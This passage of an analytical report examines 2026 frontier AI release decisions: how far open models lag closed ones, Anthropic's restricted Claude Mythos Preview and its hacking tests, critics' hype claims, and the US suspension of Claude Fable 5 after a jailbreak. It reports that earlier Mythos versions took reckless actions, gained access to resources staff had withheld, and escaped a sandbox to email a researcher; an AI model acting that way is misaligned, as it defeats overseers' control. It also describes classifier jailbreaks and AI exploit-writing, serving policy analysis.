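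Chinese companies have reacted differently. Moonshot released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 27 November, *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, praised the model as the world's largest open one. Soon afterwards, Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips* reported that MiniMax had announced M4, with 2.74 trillion parameters, and planned to publish the weights. According to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*, Alibaba promised in August to open the weights of its top model for the first time, but in November it offered a preview of that model's successor, Qwen4-Max, by subscription only and disclosed no plan to publish it.

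### How far behind open models are

The strength of the argument about foreign rivals depends on how soon open models match closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better, using an index that combines many tests.

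This definition of catching up is generous, because the open model counts as level if it beats the older closed one in at least 5% of simulated comparisons, which allow for uncertainty in the scores. If the open model must instead have the higher estimated score, the lag grows to six months. Epoch AI's earlier study, using data from January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months, so the gap had not been closing on this measure.

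AISI found that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months on hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from February, and on the longer simulated attacks it matched one from the previous November. In AISI's tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. Barry's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's own index of hacking ability. Since the two organisations use different tests, the later estimate doesn't prove that the gap has widened again.

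Most of these figures are probably too low, because developers can tune a model to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because some of the outside companies that host open models for private testing run them badly. In October the testing company Artificial Analysis gave private questions or hidden answers 60% of the weight in its index and put more weight on practical tasks. The gap between the best open model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12, according to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. The 12-point figure counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open, although its full weights were not yet out. The best model that people could download was 26 points behind.

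On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's open model Ergo 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests the lag may soon grow to up to nine months, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries and American developers have improved their defences against distillation. This is a forecast based on news reports.

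### What a lag of months means for withholding a model

A developer that withholds a dangerous model gains time until somebody else releases an equivalent. AISI calls this preparation time for defenders. If a new model can exploit a flaw in 100,000 computers, and their owners fix half of the remaining machines every month, 6,250 are still vulnerable after four months and about 780 after seven, so the difference between the two ends of AISI's range matters a great deal. In practice, repairs also slow down, because the last machines are often the ones nobody looks after.

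The time is useful only if defenders know what to fix. If the developer withholds the model from everyone, the owners of those computers may learn nothing until an open equivalent arrives. This is an argument for giving security teams restricted access first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. (Whether cheap open models could already find the same flaws is part of that dispute.)

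A developer also can't work out its deadline from these averages, because they measure the time between public releases, and a model that outsiders have never used is harder to copy. A White House science adviser has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, though several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on the technique. If distillation explains much of their progress, withholding a model should lengthen the lag.

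However, a closed competitor may shorten it. AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had recorded in two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warned that the earlier lag of four to seven months might not hold for jumps of that size. Three months later, Kimi K3 was still far behind the best American models.

The lag also depends on the attacker's equipment. In a September report by Mozilla, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the leader, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. A criminal with one computer must therefore wait longer for the same capability than a government with a data centre, unless he rents access from a company that hosts the larger model.

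Once an equally capable open model is available, withholding the closed one no longer prevents that kind of misuse. It mainly keeps the model from legitimate users, who might want the version with working safeguards. The lag is a poor guide to the risk of losing control, because the danger may come from how the developer's own model behaves inside its network, and a competitor's release doesn't make that model safer to run.

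## Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026: kept to selected partners

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that it did not plan to offer to the public because it was too good at hacking. It gave access to about 50 organisations instead, so that they could repair their software before criminals had a similar tool. According to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, this was the first time since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a developer had delayed the general release of a major language model for fear of disrupting society.

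### How Anthropic decided

Anthropic described the decision in section 1.2 of the model's *System Card* (2026). Early results during training suggested that the model would be unusually capable, so the company spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment before letting staff use an early version widely. It wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems, and had not done such a review for any previous model. The model passed, and staff began using it on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement.

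A day is long enough for many automated tests but too short to reveal rare behaviour. Understanding AI reported that Anthropic later counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use in which the model took reckless measures to finish a task. In several, it gained access to resources that staff had deliberately withheld. The worst incidents involved earlier versions of the model. One of those versions also escaped a sandbox during a test and emailed a researcher. Anthropic considered the final version its best-aligned model so far by almost every measure, but warned that such a capable model's rare failures could be very concerning.

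Anthropic said it restricted the model because of the risk of misuse. In testing, the model had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Finding a flaw is a different skill from writing an exploit, which is the input or code that uses the flaw to crash the program or take control of it.

Anthropic's technical report *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model could turn flaws in an older version of the Firefox browser into working exploits. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one the next morning. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026)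 wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to combine several small exploits into a complete attack had worried them most.

Anthropic added in a footnote to the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, did not require the restriction. The card's summary of those risks covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and AI that speeds up research, but not hacking. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low.

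The company's own rules therefore allowed it to release the model, and it chose not to. This counts in its favour, but it also means that no published threshold triggered the restriction or determined when it would end. OpenAI's restriction of GPT-2 had also lacked such thresholds.

### Project Glasswing and the head start

Anthropic called its programme for selected users Project Glasswing. Its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

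Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. They reached it through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider and did not receive the weights. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage. After that, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6. Anthropic also donated $4 million to groups that secure open-source software and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

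The case for the programme depends on a forecast that language models will help defenders more than attackers once everyone has adapted to them. Carlini and colleagues expect this because developers can have a model check new code before they ship it. They compare the models with fuzzers, programs that feed software millions of random inputs to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as security experts had feared, but they are now a standard part of defence.

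The danger is in the period before that. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a software company has to find the flaw, write a patch and get its customers to install it. If both receive the model on the same day, the attacker can exploit a flaw before customers have installed the patch.

Anyone who has the model can also search for flaws cheaply. Carlini and colleagues ran it about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000 in total. The model found several dozen flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that accepted a connection.

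A head start can fail if attackers get an equivalent model too early, or if defenders find flaws faster than they can fix them.

### The British network tests

AISI provided the best early evidence from outside the company. It tested Mythos Preview on the 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it later used to test Kimi K3, and on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes the kind of equipment that controls industrial machinery. AISI published the first results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* in April and the rest in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May.

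| Model | Company network (32 steps) | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 steps on average, never finished | Never finished |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 steps on average, finished in 3 of 10 attempts | Not finished |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts | Not finished |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Finished in 6 of 10 attempts | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts |

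No model had finished either simulation before. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles; no model could solve any of them before April 2025. The improvement from three successes to six could be due to chance, since if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still come out that far ahead almost one time in five. The newer version's three successes on Cooling Tower are stronger evidence that it had improved.

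The simulated networks had no defenders, as in the later test of Kimi K3. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

GPT-5.5's result was a problem for Anthropic's argument, because a competitor's model had equalled the first version of Mythos Preview within weeks and its launch caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) partly explains the result. Several early comparisons had used a preliminary version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version that Glasswing partners received was considerably better.

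### The charge of marketing

Some critics of the announcement thought that Anthropic had exaggerated what the model could do. Others thought it was withholding the model for commercial reasons. The two complaints are easy to confuse, but either could be true without the other, so the evidence for each has to be weighed separately.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, made the first complaint the day after the announcement. His *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* argued that Anthropic had tested the model with "sandboxing" turned off, that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that the model was only incrementally better than its predecessors. He felt that "we were played", but he also thought the demonstration showed a need for better regulation.

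Marcus was right about the Firefox test. A browser has several layers of protection, and the test involved only one, so the exploits would not have taken over a real user's computer. Most of them also relied on the same two flaws. But Carlini and colleagues reported another case in which the model combined four flaws in a browser and got through its sandboxes.

The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport also saw steady progress rather than the leap others described. In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, he pointed to a benchmark score that had risen from 66.6% to 83.1%. That is a fair reading of one number, but it also means that the model failed about half as often as before. Epoch AI also found that many of the benchmarks people first used to judge Mythos Preview were close to their ceiling, which makes a large improvement look small.

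#### Small models and isolated code

Much of the scepticism drew on an experiment by the security company AISLE. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how the company took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight models, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, detected a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Another small open model worked out the core of the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Marcus, Newport and the security expert Bruce Schneier all cited the result, so their criticisms rested partly on the same evidence.

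The same post objected that the small models had been given detailed hints, such as which code to read and what kinds of flaw to look for. In a LessWrong discussion titled *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, one reader compared this to distinguishing a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack. The reader also counted 12 false alarms in 18 tests on code without the flaw.

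At that rate, the small models would have the same problem checking a whole program that detectors of GPT-2's text had checking a whole website. If five of a program's 10,000 pieces of code contained a serious flaw, someone would have to check more than 6,600 false alarms to find those five.

AISLE still had a point, because Anthropic also divided the work. It told each copy of Mythos Preview to concentrate on one file and started with the files most likely to contain flaws. A company could build a similar system around cheaper models, and AISLE sells one, which gives it relevant experience and a reason to play down Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview ranked the files itself, whereas AISLE's researchers already knew where the flaw was. Anthropic also worried mainly about exploits, and writing one takes much more than recognising a flaw.

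#### Thousands of flaws and 198 reviews

Anthropic claimed that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that people had checked only 198 of the reports by hand. The outside experts Anthropic had hired agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of those. The company then extrapolated from these results to the rest.

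If the 198 reports had been a random sample, they would put the true rate of agreement between about 84% and 93%. But Anthropic first sent human reviewers the flaws that looked most severe, and those may have been easier to judge than the rest.

The article was right that a famous 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was not critical, as Anthropic itself had written. FFmpeg numbers the sections of each video frame and uses 65,535 to mean "no section here". An attacker can build a frame with so many sections that a real one gets that number, which makes the program write data in the wrong place and crash. Turning the crash into something worse would be hard. The article was wrong, however, to say that Mythos Preview could not exploit any of the flaws it found in Linux. Carlini and colleagues describe exploits that gave an ordinary user complete control of a Linux machine.

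#### One flaw in curl

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and televisions. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan of about 178,000 lines of curl's code. This test was more demanding than AISLE's because nobody told the model where to look. The scan report, which Stenberg received on 6 May, listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team judged that one was a real vulnerability of low severity, three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug. He concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing".

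The modest result may be explained by earlier work on curl. He said other AI tools had already led to 200 or 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, so the easier flaws were gone. He also stressed that this was one program and that all modern AI models were good at finding flaws. His evidence weakens the claim that Mythos Preview was uniquely able to find flaws, but it supports the broader warning that AI had made them much easier to find.

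Flaws also remained in curl after all this scanning. Later in May, Stenberg wrote that his team had confirmed a record twelve vulnerabilities for the next release, with half the development period still to go. Researchers, many using AI, were sending in more than one report a day. The single scan by Mythos Preview was therefore probably far from exhaustive, and people with public tools were finding flaws it had missed.

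#### What the later evidence showed

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of hacking ability, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Epoch AI could not reach a firm conclusion on whether Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities on public record at 21 major organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given its partners up to $100 million in free usage, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much computing. Mythos Preview clearly raised fewer false alarms and judged severity more accurately than earlier models, which saves the people who check the reports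 a lot of work.

Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype, and the evidence supports this for writing exploits, the skill that mattered most to Anthropic's decision. The sceptics were more accurate about finding flaws, which other models could already do well. Much of the press coverage blurred the difference between the two skills, as did Anthropic's own headline figure, a count of flaws found.

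#### Commercial motives

Anthropic's motives are harder to test. A draft of its announcement leaked before the launch because somebody misconfigured the company's website. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the draft warned that models would soon exploit flaws faster than defenders could respond. Understanding AI reported that the draft also described the model as very expensive to run.

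Understanding AI described several ways the restriction suited Anthropic. The company was short of computing power and may have been unable to serve the model to everyone. A limited launch gave it more control over the price. It also kept competitors from studying the model, although Google and Microsoft were partners and agreed to use it only for security work.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, had accused Anthropic of using a "veneer of safety" to market itself. Her remark, in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, was about the company's rewriting of its Responsible Scaling Policy, not Mythos Preview. It is still relevant because Anthropic has loosened its binding commitments and is asking the public to trust its judgment case by case. *Against credulous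 AI hype*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that people should read any announcement of a new model as advertising, though advertising can contain true claims.

These motives are plausible, but they do not show that the danger was invented. A company short of computing power and worried about hackers would behave just as Anthropic did. The restriction alone is therefore weak evidence either way about the company's sincerity. Tests of the model's exploits, especially those AISI ran, are better evidence.

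### What happened to the flaws

Six weeks into the programme, Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities they rated high or critical. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical.

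Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and it published figures as of 22 May on each stage of that work.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of these, flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Found to be real and also high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
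| Patched | 75 |

(The 530 include some flaws that maintainers had asked to receive before anyone checked them.)

Much of the Tom's Hardware objection no longer applied, because people had now checked almost nine times as many reports and found that about 91% of the flaws were real. But the reviewers rated only 62% of them as high or critical. That was worse than the 89% agreement in April, even though the new test was more lenient in one way, because either of two ratings counted as agreement. Anthropic had been too confident about severity. If the same rate holds for the remaining reports, the model has found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software, so "thousands" was a reasonable estimate.

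The last two rows of the table show the more serious problem for the head start. Maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Some of the delay was normal, because maintainers usually have 90 days to patch a flaw, and the 14% may be too low because Anthropic may have missed unannounced patches. But Anthropic also admitted that it was adding to the burden on maintainers who already had too many reports, and some had asked it to slow down.

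Stenberg was already working 50 hours a week or more, and in May his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. He asked companies that depend on curl to pay for more developers but expected little to change. Anthropic's $100 million in free usage mainly paid for finding flaws, but the shortage was of people to fix them, and Anthropic had given $4 million for that work. In June it said it would gradually shift its support towards repairs.

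Releasing a patch also creates a new danger, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then attack users who have not updated. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview was good at turning such known flaws into exploits. Defenders must therefore install patches faster than before.

### Who got access, and who could check

The launch partners were mostly very large American companies. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security services and could use the model while many of their competitors could not. Anthropic picked the partners itself but suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such work.

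A good argument for starting with large suppliers is that when Microsoft or Apple repairs its operating system, everyone who installs the update benefits, including hospitals and schools with no connection to Glasswing. Starting with large suppliers does not help an organisation that wrote its own software or bought it from a small company. The approach also depends on choosing the right suppliers, and curl was an obvious candidate. The Linux Foundation offered Stenberg access to Mythos Preview and he signed the contract, but he never received access. Someone who had it eventually ran the scan for him.

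On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join the project, including suppliers of power, water and health care. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools. On 6 October, it replaced the fixed list of partners with three tiers of access that security professionals can apply for.

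Finance ministries and central banks also reacted to the April announcement. Banks share a lot of software, so a single flaw could disrupt many of them at once. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners, and banks outside the programme had to rely on their suppliers or on public models to find the same flaws.

Outsiders could not check most of what Anthropic claimed. The security writer Davi Ottenheimer complained in flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* that the 244-page system card gave no count or list of zero-day vulnerabilities and no false-positive rate. At the time of the announcement, maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found, and Anthropic could not publish details of the rest without helping attackers.

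Carlini and colleagues conceded the difficulty and offered a partial remedy. For some of the flaws they published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document without revealing its contents. Anthropic would publish the document once the flaw was fixed, and anyone could then recompute the code to confirm that the text had not changed since April. They promised to publish each document no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw. A hash proves that Anthropic had written something by a certain date, but readers could not judge whether the flaw was real or serious until they saw the document. Until then, they had to rely on testers such as AISI, to whom Anthropic had given access.

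The restriction also partly failed on its first day, when unauthorized users gained access to the model through a contractor. This was less serious than the LLaMA leak, because a developer can close an account but cannot recall leaked weights. It still weakened the claim that only trusted defenders had the model.

Every organisation that joins such a programme adds employees and suppliers who might give an outsider access. If each of 50 organisations has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. For 200 organisations, roughly the number after the June expansion, it is 87%. Widening access made the programme fairer and more useful, but also harder to secure.

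### The June release

Anthropic had always intended to offer models of this class more widely. In April it planned to try out new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer yet had the safeguards it needed for a general release. It expected many competitors to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months.

One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, models of the same class, under stronger safeguards. Mythos 5 was slightly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had withheld. It succeeded in 36.7% of attempts on a test of start-to-finish attacks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview, according to figures that Epoch AI collected.

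Defenders had had nine weeks since the announcement, but most of the serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by late May were still unpatched at that point. After 9 June, far more people could use a model of this class, so defenders would keep their head start only if the safeguards reliably blocked attackers. A working jailbreak could end that head start in a day. The US government ordered the suspension of both models in June.

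## Claude Fable 5, June 2026: taken offline by government order

Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to keep all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. In the earlier cases of GPT-2, Galactica and Mythos Preview, the developer rather than a government had decided to withhold the model.

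| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases one model in two forms: Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for selected partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the US Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce's letter arrives at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, and both models are offline by about 10 p.m. |
| 26 June | Commerce allows a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
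| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but different safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers block most requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to Project Glasswing partners. Anyone who fully bypassed Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have access to the hacking abilities that Anthropic had withheld from the public in April.

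### A phone call and a 90-minute deadline

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable 5 in the week of its release when they found a way to word requests so that the model identified a number of software flaws. For one flaw, it also wrote code showing how to exploit it.

According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (Fortune, 2026), Amazon then told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

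Accounts of what happened on 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had talked to Anthropic for hours early that day without persuading it to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and wouldn't describe the threat.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent the letter. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised that he would have to take the models offline, he called Lutnick, who replied that this was the goal. A US official gave this account in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). American criminals could have used the jailbreak as well as foreign ones could, and if this account is right, the ban on foreigners was mainly a legal means of closing the service.

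### The government's case

The administration did not publish its evidence. David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, gave its most detailed public defence on X the next day. He said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the government acted "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He argued that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was serious by any definition. A person briefed on Amodei's conversations told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Anthropic had been happy to discuss the problem.

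Other officials defended the order anonymously in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). One complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway, and another said "our hands were tied". Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved the release. Both accounts may be true if the officials who heard about Fable in advance were not the ones who became alarmed on 11 June.

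Officials also had an older grievance. Herrera and Nolan, drawing partly on reporting by The Washington Post, write that Anthropic got government approval for 111 more organisations to use Mythos, then told officials it had added about 50 others. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the firm promptly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. Even so, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

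Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that suspected Chinese use of Mythos was part of the reason for the order. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Fear of spying would explain a ban on foreign nationals much better than the jailbreak does, and might explain why officials reacted so strongly to Amazon's report.

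Critics suspected that the order was revenge against Anthropic, which was already suing over a Pentagon decision to label it a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon had made that decision after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the denial harder to believe by publicly celebrating the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company.

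### Did the jailbreak matter?

Anthropic argued on 12 June that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. It then tested this claim. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that all eight models tested, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack.

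Several outsiders agreed with this argument about marginal risk. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day. She thought the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". Anthropic had chosen her to read the report, but more than 100 security researchers also publicly objected to the ban, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026).

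Anthropic's comparison shows that the jailbreak gave its users little they could not get elsewhere. It doesn't show whether the same method could have unlocked something more dangerous, which should still be checked. Fable 5 was capable of more harm than GPT-5.5, so an equally successful jailbreak of Fable 5 could be more worrying.

Anthropic responded that it had built in a wide safety margin by deliberately setting Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. A minor jailbreak then gets the user answers to some of these requests, while the classifiers still stop the dangerous ones. A more serious jailbreak unlocks one harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak, the worst kind, unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

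The two sides give different accounts of the government tests that could have settled how wide the gap was. The US official who spoke to Axios said that CAISI (the Commerce Department's testing centre) and the NSA had judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". These accounts may be compatible, since a strong safeguard can still need repair, but neither includes results that outsiders could check.

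Anthropic also warned that the government's standard, applied to every developer, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That is correct if the standard requires models to have no jailbreaks, since many security experts think every current model has some and know of no complete fix. But an official described a narrower standard to Axios, under which models at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration. He did not think any other model had reached that level yet.

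That would have spared most releases in June 2026, but perhaps not for long, since GPT-5.5 had already matched an early version of Mythos Preview in one of AISI's tests. Officials had also not named a test that developers could use to check whether their models were above the threshold.

### Why export law fits a hosted model badly

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce has often sent such letters to companies selling chip technology to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called this letter's breadth unprecedented because it applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including inside the United States.

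The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identified two legal grounds in the letter. One was a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule against exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for concern about such exports, but it found no precedent for using the rule to require a licence for every foreigner regardless of country.

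Export law also covers a "deemed export", the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States. For example, an engineer in Texas who shows a foreign colleague the design of a missile part has transferred the technology, just as if the engineer had mailed it overseas. But someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, and the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. Commerce took the view in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

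In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein distinguished three things that Commerce might claim to control: the model's weights, particular answers, and any use of the running model. He considered the weights the best fit for export controls, but controlling them would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including people it needed to fix the jailbreak. Particular answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled information, but that theory can't easily justify blocking a Canadian who wants help with a spreadsheet unless Anthropic's filters are too weak to distinguish the two requests. The order covered any use of the running model, which is the hardest of the three to call an export.

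Commerce's best reply may be that access gradually gives away the technology through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that the same regulations exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though an expert can laboriously work back from it to the programmer's original. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access to a model an export.

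The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless made a broader case for the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026). Loveless pointed out that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This is a good reason for Congress to give Commerce the power, but it does not show that Commerce already had it. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority was at least plausible, while Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

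An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, and Commerce lifted it a week later. The order had taken the model offline within five hours, long before a court could have considered it. Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties, so Anthropic had a strong reason to comply before contesting the order, whatever its lawyers thought.

### The new classifier and its cost

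Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where they reviewed the model's behaviour with government specialists. The company also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model.

The classifier also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging, but Anthropic didn't publish how many. If the classifier wrongly stopped one more request in every hundred, a service that handled ten million programming requests a day would turn away 100,000 more.

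Much of this burden falls on defenders. Moussouris had argued that defence won't keep up with attack unless AI models help people find flaws in exactly this way. Defenders and attackers whose requests are blocked may still get an answer, because Opus 4.8 and other weaker models found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. On Anthropic's own evidence, then, the classifier made little difference to what a criminal could do, and its main benefit was to get the model back online. It may have been more useful than that if officials were right that the bypass was a sign of a deeper weakness.

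### Grading a jailbreak

The two sides had no agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak was. On 30 June Anthropic proposed four criteria, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In an invented example of how they work, a security researcher discovers a prompt that gets a model to write working attacks on one manufacturer's office printers. A month later, somebody publishes a free program that automates the trick.

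| Criterion | When the researcher finds it | A month later |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far does it take the user beyond existing tools? | High. Other models spot the printer's flaws but can't write the attack | High |
| Breadth: for how many kinds of attack does it work? | Low. It works only for these printers | Low |
| Ease of weaponization: how little effort does it take to turn it into an attack? | Low. It succeeds once in 40 tries, and an expert has to correct the result | High. The program does the retries and corrections |
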